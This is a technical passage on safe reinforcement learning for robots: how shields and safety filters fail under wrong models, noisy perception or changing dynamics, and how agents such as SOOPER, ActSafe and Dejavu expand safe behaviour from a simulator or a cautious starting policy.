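The number of interventions after training gives a rough idea of how much a policy depends on its shield. Krasowski and colleagues trained policies on the pendulum with projection and a discrete-action version of PPO. When tested, policies that had learned from the corrected actions still needed correction at 28% of steps. The figure was 3% for policies that had learned from their own proposals, and it rounded to zero when training also included a penalty. In the tests by Markgraf and colleagues, the quadrotor policy triggered the shield 194 times per episode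 when trained without a penalty, and still did so 46 times when trained with the heaviest one.

A count of zero is encouraging, but it covers only the situations in the test episodes. The shield also kept the agent out of dangerous states throughout training, so the agent never practised recovering from them. If a gust pushes an unshielded drone into such a state, its training will not have prepared its policy to respond. Krasowski and colleagues state that the safety guarantee generally holds only while the check remains between the agent and its environment.

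## What is left of a shield's guarantee when its model is wrong?

A shield's safety proof covers only its model. An algorithm proved the drone shield in the wall example safe by checking every gust in the model, and none of those gusts carries the drone more than one cell. Suppose a real gust can carry it two cells. The drone is flying at speed 2 with 5 free cells ahead, and the shield lets it hold its speed because, under the model, it will have at least 2 free cells left. A two-cell gust leaves it with 1. At speed 2 that is outside the winning region, so no action is certain to avoid the wall, even if no later gust carries the drone more than one cell.

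The guarantee carries over to the real drone only if every next state that can follow an action in reality is also possible in the model. If the shield works with probabilities, the real probabilities must lie within the range it allows for. If the model also includes events that never happen in reality, the shield is no less safe, but it blocks some harmless actions.

There are four common ways to miss this condition:

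| Fault | Example with the drone |
|---|---|
| Wrong probabilities | Gusts come at 10% of steps, not 1% |
| Missing transitions | A gust can carry the drone two cells |
| Wrong perception of the state | The camera reports 5 free cells when there are 3 |
| Drifting dynamics | A worn propeller means the drone can no longer slow down at every step |

Wrong probabilities don't affect the shield in the wall example, because it works however often gusts come, but they do affect shields that allow a small risk.

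### Building a shield from samples

A designer who doesn't know the probabilities can estimate them by trying each action many times and counting the results. One fall in 100 trials suggests a fall chance of 0.01, but the true chance could easily be higher. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the shield from Clopper–Pearson intervals instead of single estimates. At 95% confidence, the interval for one fall in 100 trials runs from 0.0003 to 0.054. Its upper end is the fall chance at which one fall or fewer in 100 trials would be unlikely.

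A shield's guarantee depends on all of its intervals being right at once, so each must be wider than it would need to be on its own. In a model with 10,000 transitions, an overall confidence of 95% allows each interval an error probability of only 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. At that level, one fall in 100 trials gives an upper limit of about 0.15 on the probability of falling.

The intervals define a robust MDP, in which an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities the intervals allow. For each state s, the method computes β(s), an upper bound on the risk of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible against this adversary. If β at the starting state is above the permitted risk p, the method can't build a shield.

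While the agent is running, the shield keeps track of a violation budget y, which starts at p. At each step, the agent chooses a probability ρ(a) for each action and a budget v_a(s′) for each state that might come next. Every next budget must be at least β(s′), and together they must satisfy

Σₐ ρ(a) · max over P̂ of Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) v_a(s′) ≤ y,

where P̂ ranges over the probabilities that the intervals allow. The average budget can therefore never rise from one step to the next. A state that violates the rule always has a budget of 1, so the probability of reaching one can't exceed the starting budget p.

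In an example from Heck and colleagues, a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a fatal action, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A budget makes the agent commit before the toss to how much risk it may take in each room. If the coin is fair, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which averages 0.5. It may then take the fatal action in room 1 but never in room 2.

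Now suppose the samples show only that the chance of room 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. A budget of 1 there would average 0.6 in the worst case, which is above the limit of 0.5. The agent can therefore assign room 1 a budget of at most 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and may take the fatal action there with at most that probability. If it uses this full budget and the coin is in fact fair, its total risk is about 0.42. The remaining 0.08 goes unused because the agent doesn't know the coin's exact odds.

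Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for every model in the set. They also prove that if β is exact, then for any policy that is safe for the whole set, the shield allows a policy with the same return. Their program uses a simpler rule that raises the budgets of all possible next states by the same amount above β. In the coin example, this rule would give each room a budget of 0.5.

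### Tests with point estimates and intervals

The method was tested on two versions each of three small environments. In the first, an agent had to keep a media buffer from running empty while limiting its use of fast downloads. The second was a grid with bombs, where the agent slipped on 10% of its steps. The third was a Pac-Man game in which the agent collected coins and had to avoid a ghost with a probability of at least 0.95, or 0.5 in the version where the agent could slip. The number of samples for each action in each state ranged from 10 to 20,000.

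Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often missed the required level of safety at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the method could build one. They reduced the agent's reward somewhat when samples were few, but this loss shrank as the intervals narrowed. In the slippery Pac-Man game, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety.

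The safety measurements are rough, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the results average three training runs. A policy that fails in 10% of episodes, twice the limit in the ordinary Pac-Man game, would have about a one in five chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure. The proof is stronger evidence than these measurements, as long as its assumptions hold.

A shield's guarantee depends partly on what is assumed about transitions that never appeared in the samples. If a robot crosses a ledge 100 times without falling, the upper limit on its fall chance is 0.036. More crossings without a fall lower that limit but never bring it to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues gave their method a list of the possible transitions in one set of tests, and the smallest probability that any possible transition could have in another. If that minimum is 0.01, for example, 368 crossings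 without a fall are enough to conclude, at the same confidence, that the robot can't fall. The conclusion could be wrong if the true minimum is lower.

### More samples from the wrong simulator

In these tests, the samples came from the same environment in which the agents later ran. A robot's designer would usually have to take them from a simulator, because so many are needed. The Pac-Man shield's model has 4,624 states, even without the coins, so 1,000 samples of just one action in each state would require about 4.6 million trials. Intervals computed from simulator samples describe the simulator and don't measure how much it differs from the real robot.

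Suppose the ledge robot may fall on at most 2% of its trips, and the long route carries no risk. In the table, a simple shield allows the ledge only if the upper limit on the chance of a fall there is at most 0.02 per trip. A budget shield lets the robot mix the two routes, so the share of trips along the ledge can be up to 0.02 divided by that upper limit.

| Trials | Falls | 95% interval | Simple shield | Largest ledge share with a budget | Real fall rate at that share |
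|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated | 1 | 0.0003 to 0.054 | Blocks | 0.37 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 simulated | 100 | 0.008 to 0.012 | Allows | 1 | 0.10 |
| 100 real | 10 | 0.049 to 0.176 | Blocks | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 real | 1,000 | 0.094 to 0.106 | Blocks | 0.19 | 0.019 |

More real trials let the robot use the ledge more often while staying within its limit, but more simulated trials make it less safe. After 100 simulated trials, the interval is already too low to include the real risk of 0.10, but it is wide enough that the simple shield blocks the ledge. After 10,000, the sampling error has almost disappeared but the simulator's bias is unchanged, so the shield allows an action with five times the permitted risk. About 800 simulated trials would be enough for the shield to allow it.

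To restore the guarantee, the designer has to widen the interval by a bound on the simulator's bias. With a bound of 0.09, the upper limit from 10,000 simulated trials rises to 0.102. The budget shield then allows the ledge on 19.6% of trips, and the robot falls on 1.96% of all trips. The uncertainty charge in the constrained problem needed the same margin, and simulated trials can't supply it in either case.

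### Relearning the model during training

A shield can also improve its model with data from the real system while the agent learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Its method counts transitions during training and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.95, even under the worst transition probabilities within the estimated intervals.

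A robust shield can prevent the exploration that would correct it. Suppose an action's risk is estimated from data at between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. The shield blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the interval never narrows. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows the action. Brorholt and colleagues mostly used robust shields, but let the agent ignore the shield at 5% of steps and pick any action at random. When they confined these random actions to what the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But the shield can't guarantee safety during training if the agent is sometimes allowed to ignore it.

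In most of the environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as a shield built on the true probabilities. The difference from unshielded learning was largest in a task where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and may be dragged in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, even though training penalised violations heavily. The adaptive shield reduced this to 3.9%, and a shield built on the true model reduced it to 4.5%. However, the adaptive shield was much more restrictive than the true-model shield, and its agent earned a reward of 8.27 compared with 19.86.

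Planning for the worst case did not always give the safest policy. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often. The intervals along that route became narrow, which made it look safer than routes with little data, so the shield kept the agent on it. Optimistic shields left the agent freer to find alternatives. More frequent updates made the final policy less safe in this task. It was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes with an update every 250 episodes, and in 7.0% with one every 2,000. The best update interval differed from task to task.

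### When the dynamics change

Counts from many episodes help only if the probabilities stay the same. If the dynamics change, the old data no longer describe the system, and the shield can fail until it has learned a new model.

*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested a shield whose model became wrong partway through the experiment. The shield used a small neural network to predict where each action would take a robot on a 10-by-10 grid with 16 holes. For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one square, and the shield prevented all falls. The ground then became slippery, so each action moved the robot two squares, and it immediately began to fall into holes. The falls became rarer as the network learned the new movement.

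Their remedy widens the forbidden area around each hole by the size of the latest prediction error. If the robot lands one square beyond where the model predicted, the shield also forbids the squares next to every hole. The shield then blocks moves that the outdated model predicts will stop just short of a hole but that would actually slide the robot into it. The wider margin stays until the model has predicted 800 steps in a row correctly.

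| Method | Share of unsafe states, average over 50 trials |
|---|---|
| No shield | 0.772% |
| Shield | 0.0156% |
| Shield with widening margin | 0.00179% |

The margin cut the remaining failures by a factor of almost nine, and 60% of the trials had no failures. It can't prevent a failure on the first slippery step, because it stays at zero until something goes wrong. The robot also took longer to learn a new route, since the wider margin often blocked its old one. In 2 of the 50 trials, the robot never recovered after the ground returned to normal. It needed a better model to stop falling, but the falls kept it from collecting useful data to retrain the model.

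Relearning a whole model takes time, and a robot that picks up a heavy load needs a new one at once. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, prepare for changes in properties such as mass and friction, which the robot can't observe directly. Before training the policy, they fit a set of neural networks g₁, …, g_k to recorded movements. The prediction for the next state is a weighted sum,

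ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

and only the weights b change while the robot is running. A least-squares fit to its recent movements gives new weights quickly, without retraining the networks or the policy.

The shield then samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and requires a safety margin that depends on recent prediction errors. It sets the margin by conformal prediction, which ranks past errors and uses a high one as the limit for the next. With 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 2%, the limit is the 98th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it stays within the limit at least 98% of the time. A sudden change breaks this assumption, so Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the limit as new errors come in.

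They prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

where δ is the failure rate of the error limit and ε, between 0 and 1, depends on how often the shield finds a safe action. If it always finds one, ε is zero and the bound is δ, or 2% in their tests. At ε = 0.1, the bound rises to 11.8%. At ε = 1 it is 100%, which rules out nothing. The theorem doesn't limit ε, and the paper acknowledges that guaranteeing a value of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

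In simulation, they trained two robots on four tasks each, with gravity, mass, friction and two other parameters between 0.3 and 1.7. They then tested the policies at values of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a safety term in training, gave a better balance of return and violations than six other methods, even though those received the true parameters as input. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to run. They warn of "false confidence" if engineers rely on the probabilities in conditions that the recorded movements cover poorly.

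This shield typically checks only one or two steps ahead, because its prediction errors compound over time. Without an extra margin, this check would let the drone in the wall example speed up with 8 free cells left, because the collision comes at the third step. Tests by Brorholt and colleagues show how badly a short lookahead can perform. In their crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, then follows it for 100 steps.

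| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity well, reward | Gravity well, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A designer with an inaccurate model therefore has to choose between missing late dangers and relying on poor long-range predictions.

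### When the shield misreads the state

A shield with a perfect model of the dynamics can still fail if it is given the wrong state. If the drone has 3 free cells but its camera reports 5, the shield lets it hold a speed of 2, and a gust then pushes it to the wall with no room to stop.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn the camera's single estimate into a list of possible states. The method first runs the vision network on images with known positions to measure how often lists of different lengths would miss the true position. It then makes the lists long enough to include the true position in, say, 95% of cases. The shield allows an action only if it would be safe in every state on the list. If the list for the drone runs from 3 to 5 free cells, the drone has to slow down.

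The test used a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network sorted camera images into 15 combinations of position and heading, and 825 images were used to set the length of the lists of possible states. The lists generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. But a longer list makes it more likely that no action is safe in all of its states. If the robot might be at either edge, for example, steering left or right could take it off the taxiway. At 95% coverage, the robot was rarely left without a safe action, and in some settings it completed its run more often than with an ordinary shield. At 99% and 99.5%, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

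High coverage matters because the robot takes many images. If each list had a 95% chance of including the true state and errors were independent, the chance of missing it at least once in 30 images would be 79%. At 99.5% coverage, the chance would be 14%.

The coverage figure also applies only to images like those in the calibration set. Scarbro and colleagues collected those images by placing the robot at random on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some positions much more often than others. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot and repeating the calibration, but leave this, and a proof of safety for the whole system, to future work. Their theorem for perfect perception gives only a weak guarantee over long runs. If the shield allows a risk of λ per action, the total risk over n steps can be as high as 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 96% for λ = 0.1 and 30 steps.

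A delay can make a correct reading wrong by the time the shield uses it. Suppose the drone's last reading showed 7 free cells, and the drone has since flown one step at speed 2. It now has 4 or 5 free cells, depending on the wind. Holding its speed is safe with 5 cells but not with 4, so a shield that allows for the delay must make it slow down. The longer the delay, the more possible states the shield has to consider, and the fewer actions are safe in all of them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations and tests shields against collisions with other road users in driving simulators.

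### When no action passes the check

If its model is correct, the drone's shield always allows at least one action. After the two-cell gust at the start of this section, it allows none, because the drone is at speed 2 with 1 free cell and every action could lead to a collision. Having no allowed action can therefore be a sign that the model is wrong. It can also happen with a correct model if the shield accepts some risk, because an action with acceptable risk can lead to a state where every action is too risky.

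The shield still needs a rule for this case, since a flying drone can't do nothing. A predictive filter normally continues with the last plan that passed its check, but that plan was safe from the predicted state, and the gust has put the drone somewhere else. The shields of Brorholt and colleagues allow every action whose estimated safety is within one percentage point of the best available. Kwon and colleagues take the sampled action with the highest safety score. Under both rules, the drone would slow down, which avoids the wall unless another gust comes. Holding its speed would hit the wall even without another gust. Both rules reduce the risk of a crash, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

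Scarbro and colleagues instead end the run when the list is empty. They suggest that in practice the robot could take another image, stop or alert a human operator. They also note that a stuck state can be an early warning that continuing without human control is risky. Stopping works well for a robot on a taxiway but not for an aircraft in flight.

Filters that solve an optimisation problem often avoid an empty result with a slack variable, an amount by which the solution may exceed the limit at a price. In the earlier barrier-function example, a robot 1 metre from a wall may approach at up to 1 m/s. With a slack variable z, the filter chooses the speed u that solves

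minimise (u − u_policy)² + ρz, subject to u ≤ 1 + z and z ≥ 0,

where u_policy is the speed that the policy proposes and ρ is the price of the slack. The problem now always has a solution, but the limit has become a soft penalty.

If the penalty weight ρ is too low, the filter breaks the limit even when a safe action exists. For example, if the policy proposes 3 m/s and ρ = 2, the best solution is z = 1, so the robot approaches at 2 m/s, twice the safe speed. The violation disappears once ρ reaches 4. However, the weight needed depends on the proposal, and for 11 m/s it is 20. A filter that never broke its limit in tests could therefore do so when the policy proposes something more extreme. A squared penalty, ρz², always leaves some violation. For a proposal of 3 m/s, the violation is 2/(1 + ρ), or 0.02 m/s at ρ = 99.

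A safer filter first finds the smallest slack that leaves any action available, then fixes the slack at that value and looks for the action closest to the proposal. This way, it exceeds the limit only when it has to. It still uses the model to calculate the slack, so a model error can make the slack too small or too large.

Designers can also choose which limits to soften. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions* (Li and Lee, 2026) describes an option for chemical reactors and similar systems that softens selected limits on the state but keeps hard limits on the controls and a hard outer bound on the state. For a robot, the preferred distance from a wall could be soft and a smaller minimum distance hard. This reduces the number of situations in which the filter permits no action, but a large enough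 disturbance can still push the robot past the hard limit, where the filter again has no permitted action.

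## How can an agent keep learning safely in the real system?

A policy and a shield built on the same inaccurate simulator share its errors. Data from the real system can correct both, but the agent has to act in that system to collect the data.

A simulator can become outdated even if it was accurate when it was built. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that fits a simulator to past sales and uses it to decide how much each store should order. If demand rises and a store sells out, the retailer learns that all its stock sold, but not whether a larger order would have sold too. Refitting the simulator to these sales can therefore miss the change. The retailer has to try larger orders to find out, and some of those will lose money.

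A penalty can't protect the agent during this phase, because the agent learns how often an action fails by taking it. Suppose the ledge robot starts with the simulated fall chance of 0.01 and treats this estimate as if it came from one fall in 100 real trips. With a penalty of 100 per fall, it will switch to the long route once its estimate passes 0.04. At the real fall chance of 0.10, the switch takes about 50 trips and five falls. A penalty of 500 would keep the robot off the ledge from the start and prevent these falls, but the robot would never learn how dangerous the ledge is.

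In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the basic obstacle is that the agent must learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. The paper argues that this requires some extra assumption. Most methods assume that the agent starts with some safe behaviour and that similar actions have similar results.

### Expanding from a safe start

The main approach has four steps:

1. Start with a policy, or a region of states, that is safe in reality.
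2. Fit a model to real data, with error margins wide enough to contain the truth with high probability.
3. Try something new only if it is safe under the worst prediction within those margins.
4. Use the new data to narrow the margins, then repeat from step 3.

Suppose a robot must stop within 1 metre, and its designer knows only that 1 m/s is a safe speed. The designer also assumes that each extra 1 m/s adds at most 0.8 metres to the stopping distance, and that measurements are accurate to within 0.05 metres. In reality, the robot brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v.

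| Speed tried (m/s) | Measured distance (m) | Largest possible distance (m) | Highest speed now allowed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.06 |
| 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 2.72 |
| 2.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 2.98 |
| 2.98 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 3.06 |

The speeds approach 3.08 m/s, slightly below the true limit of 3.16, because the robot always allows for the measurement error. The guarantee depends on the assumed 0.8. If the designer had assumed 0.3, the robot would have tried 3.83 m/s next and taken 1.47 metres to stop.

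Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) apply this idea to whole regions of states in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They use a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the goal state and positive elsewhere, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from a region v(x) ≤ c lowers v, the system can't leave that region. The agent doesn't know the next state exactly, so it requires

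v(μ(x, u)) + Lβσ(x, u) < v(x),

where μ is the predicted next state after action u, σ is the model's uncertainty, β scales that uncertainty and L is the steepest rate at which v changes. The algorithm checks a slightly stricter condition on a grid of states, to cover the gaps between them, and finds the largest region that passes. It then looks for the most uncertain action whose worst predicted result stays inside the region. After trying it, the agent can return to its current safe policy.

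The proof assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, with known limits on their steepness and complexity. The designer must also supply a Lyapunov function v and an initial policy that works in some small region. With high probability, the agent then never leaves the true safe region. After a finite number of measurements, it has also explored everything it could certify as safe if it knew how its actions affect v to within a small error ε.

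In the paper's experiment, the initial model of a simulated pendulum had too low a mass and no friction, so the first policy could balance the pendulum only near upright. After 50 measurements, the safe region was larger, control was much better and the pendulum had never fallen. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value made learning too slow. This lowers the confidence level, which then applies to each state separately. The grid is also impractical for larger robots. With 100 points per variable, it has 10,000 points for a pendulum but 10⁴⁸ for a robot with 12 joints, each with an angle and a speed.

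A predictive filter plans from the current state, so it doesn't need the grid. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) build one in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, using a learned model with bounds on its prediction error. This filter gives the agent a safe action throughout learning, with high probability.

### Judging whole policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) also avoids the grid, by judging policies instead of states. It keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data so far and calculates a policy's expected cost in the worst of them. A new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy already in the set whose worst-case cost is below the budget.

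ActSafe first explores by choosing the safe policies whose results are most uncertain. Exploring only for reward could keep the agent from finding the best policy, which may lie outside the initial safe set and may take data from low-reward areas to reach. Once the safe set is large enough, the agent switches to maximising reward.

The proof assumes that the agent starts with at least one safe policy, that the dynamics are smooth, and that the random noise has a known size. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode and the final policy is close to the best one the agent could reach by safe expansion. The number of episodes needed can be enormous. Its formula includes the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that part by 64.

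On two simulated balancing tasks, ActSafe committed no safety violations during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke the limits but ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks, which can't predict danger until it has been trained on some data. They therefore let every agent practice for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, without counting violations. After that, ActSafe committed far fewer violations than the other methods, but still some. On a real robot, this practice would have to happen under supervision or in a simulator.

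An agent can safely expand its set of known safe actions only if experience with them provides information about actions it hasn't tried. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves that safe learning is otherwise impossible. If even perfect knowledge of the known safe actions can't establish that any other action is safe, an agent that must stay safe can never try another, and its total loss compared with the best safe behaviour grows in proportion to time.

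The ledge is such a case if walking the long route provides no information about the ledge's grip. Even if the ledge were perfectly safe, a robot that must avoid all risk would take the long route forever and lose 4 units of reward per trip.

### What must the agent know in advance?

Theorists use regret to measure the total return that an agent loses during safe learning, compared with the best safe policy. If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, 100 times as many episodes produce only ten times the regret, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

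Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) achieve this under a limit that must hold at every step in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. They assume that transition probabilities and safety costs are linear functions of d known features. Over K episodes of H steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their regret is at most

d^(3/2)H³√K/Δ,

where Δ is a parameter that depends on the safety constraint. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of dH√K and H/Δ². A small Δ therefore makes safe learning expensive for any algorithm.

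The agent must start with a set of states and actions that it can stay within safely, with known safety costs, and a list of the possible next states after every action. The drone shield also needed such a list. An error in the list can make the agent avoid the best action forever or enter a dangerous state.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) drops both requirements. It assumes only that some safe policy exists, and the agent isn't given that policy. The algorithm first treats every state as safe, so the agent learns which states are dangerous by entering them. Once the data show that a state is dangerous, the algorithm marks it and works backwards from it, as the drone shield's algorithm does.

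Over T steps in an environment with S states and A actions, the total amount by which costs exceed the limit is at most on the order of

√(ST) + S²AH².

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the first term in general. If every dangerous state exceeds the limit by a clear margin, the total violation stops growing with T, so the agent eventually learns to avoid danger. But the second term can be large, for example 4 million with 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode. Each step can exceed the limit by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative for the first 4 million steps. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also assumes only that a safe policy exists, which the agent need not know, and allows violations during exploration.

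The same divide appears with budgets on average cost. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025), the agent knows a safe policy and never goes over budget. It falls back on that policy only a logarithmic number of times, so its regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent may use unsafe policies during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability every later policy is safe.

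Without prior knowledge of what is safe, an agent can violate a constraint with its first action. Suppose a trolley must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its track and is at 0.9 metres. If the agent doesn't know which way the motor turns, pushing in either direction could send the trolley over the limit, and doing nothing could let it roll there. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that no method can guarantee a safe first step without such knowledge.

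Learning safely may require only modest prior knowledge. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies a system with linear dynamics and two unknown parameters. Its main assumption about prior knowledge amounts to being able to identify one safe controller, apart from terms that become negligible over long runs.

### True and false starts from a simulator

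A simulator that is wrong about much of the environment can still supply this first policy, because the policy may need only a small part of that environment. Berkenkamp and colleagues' model had the wrong mass and no friction, but the policy derived from it still worked near the upright position. The ledge simulator is accurate about the long route, so always taking that route is also a safe first policy in the real system.

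The same simulator can also give the agent a misleading starting point, because it makes the ledge look ten times safer than it is. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) gives a small example in which the simulator's shortest path to the goal passes through a state from which the real agent can't recover.

Real data may not correct the mistake of starting with an unsafe policy. The theoretical version of ActSafe only adds policies to its safe set, so an unsafe initial policy stays there. The practical version recalculates the worst-case cost after each episode and can reject the policy, but by then the agent may have used it. Testing the policy first also risks a fall. Showing with 95% confidence that the robot falls on at most 2% of trips takes 149 real trips without a fall, but on the real ledge it would first fall after about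 ten trips on average.

### Handing control back to the simulator's policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. The agent then learns a better policy in the real system and keeps the cautious one as a fallback.

Before each action, SOOPER pessimistically estimates the future cost if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the fallback. It adds this estimate to the cost so far in the episode. Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost so far is 10. If the estimate is 12, the total is 22 and the agent may act. If the estimate is 16, the total of 26 exceeds the budget and the fallback takes over.

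The new policy trains in a model learned from real data. When a handover to the fallback would happen, the simulated episode ends with a reward equal to a cautious estimate of the fallback's return. This trains the policy to avoid handovers when it can safely get a higher return. The policy also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it can learn the task and expand the safe set at the same time. ActSafe instead explores in a separate phase, during which returns can be very poor.

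Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode with high probability, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They assume a known bound on the simulator's error and a fallback that is safe for any dynamics within that bound. If the bound is too small, the proof covers neither the fallback nor the learning that depends on it.

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its limits on all five tasks where the training dynamics differed from the test dynamics. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a hand-built simulator. Across five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the fallback's reward, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

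### Testing a new policy before it acts

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses the simulator only to propose improvements. A safe policy keeps running in the real system, and the paper's method, Dejavu, uses data from that policy to estimate the cost of a new policy that has never run there.

The method reweights each recorded action by how much more or less often the new policy would take it. Suppose the current policy takes the ledge on 5% of trips and the new one would take it on 10%. In 1,000 real trips, the robot takes the ledge about 50 times and falls five times. Each of those falls counts double, so the estimate is ten falls per 1,000 trips, or 1%. That is the new policy's true fall rate, and the calculation doesn't use the simulator's estimate of the risk.

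The method can't evaluate actions that the current policy never takes, so a robot that always takes the long route provides no evidence about the ledge. The weights also multiply over many steps, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. For example, if the new policy is 5% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the final weight is about 131. Tangri and Calliess therefore keep each new policy close to the current one.

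Dejavu deploys a new policy only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. The bound is valid at every sample size, so an operator can check it as data arrive and stop testing as soon as the policy passes. To keep the guarantee over an unlimited number of updates, the method divides a fixed error probability among all the tests. In the experiments, this probability was 7.5%, and another 2.5% was allowed for the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. The probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was therefore at most 10%, provided that the weights stayed below a set maximum.

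A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but it slows learning. Policies trained in it are more likely to be unsafe or close to the limit, and the closer a policy is to the limit, the more data it needs to pass. When random variation is the main difficulty, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the data required.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators. Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three and earned more reward than SPiDR, which also stayed safe but needed a penalty tuned to each task. CPO learned directly in the target environment and earned the most reward, but it frequently deployed policies that broke the safety limit. The target environments were also simulations.

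### When the system keeps changing

The proofs for ActSafe, SOOPER and Dejavu assume that the real dynamics stay fixed. If the dynamics drift, data from the current policy may not show a change that affects only alternatives to that policy, as in the retailer's stores.

Parikh and colleagues propose limited experiments to find such changes. The operator tries other actions at random on a sample of machines for a fixed period, while the rest continue as before. A budget limits the loss that the refitted simulator predicts from these trials. In simulations of a vending machine fleet, experiments gave the best results in most scenarios when stocking mistakes were expensive and a change in demand had reached many machines. When mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than a few per cent.

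The budget guarantees a limit on the real loss only if the system hasn't changed since calibration. If it has, the simulator may underestimate the loss from a trial. A vending machine operator can recover from a week of poor sales, but a single trial on a robot near people could cause serious harm, and limiting the trial to a few robots wouldn't make that harm less severe.

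## What do side-by-side tests show?

Researchers have mostly compared these methods in pairs. Some tests compare a fixed penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, or one constrained method with another. Others compare an agent with a shield to one without. The results depend heavily on the information each agent had at the start.

### Two ways to enforce a budget in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and used it to compare several constrained algorithms. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods matched or outperformed CPO on Safety Gym.

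The Safety Gym result favours one way of enforcing a budget over another, not fixed penalties. *HASARD* reuses one of the Lagrangian methods and describes its multiplier as continuously adjusted to hold the cost to a set threshold. The result doesn't show whether either approach would beat a well-chosen fixed weight.

The benchmark also covers violations during training, which researchers can measure as the average cost over the whole run. The post announcing it, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Neither type of algorithm can do this from scratch, because both learn from violations.

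### Fixed and adjusted penalties in a video game

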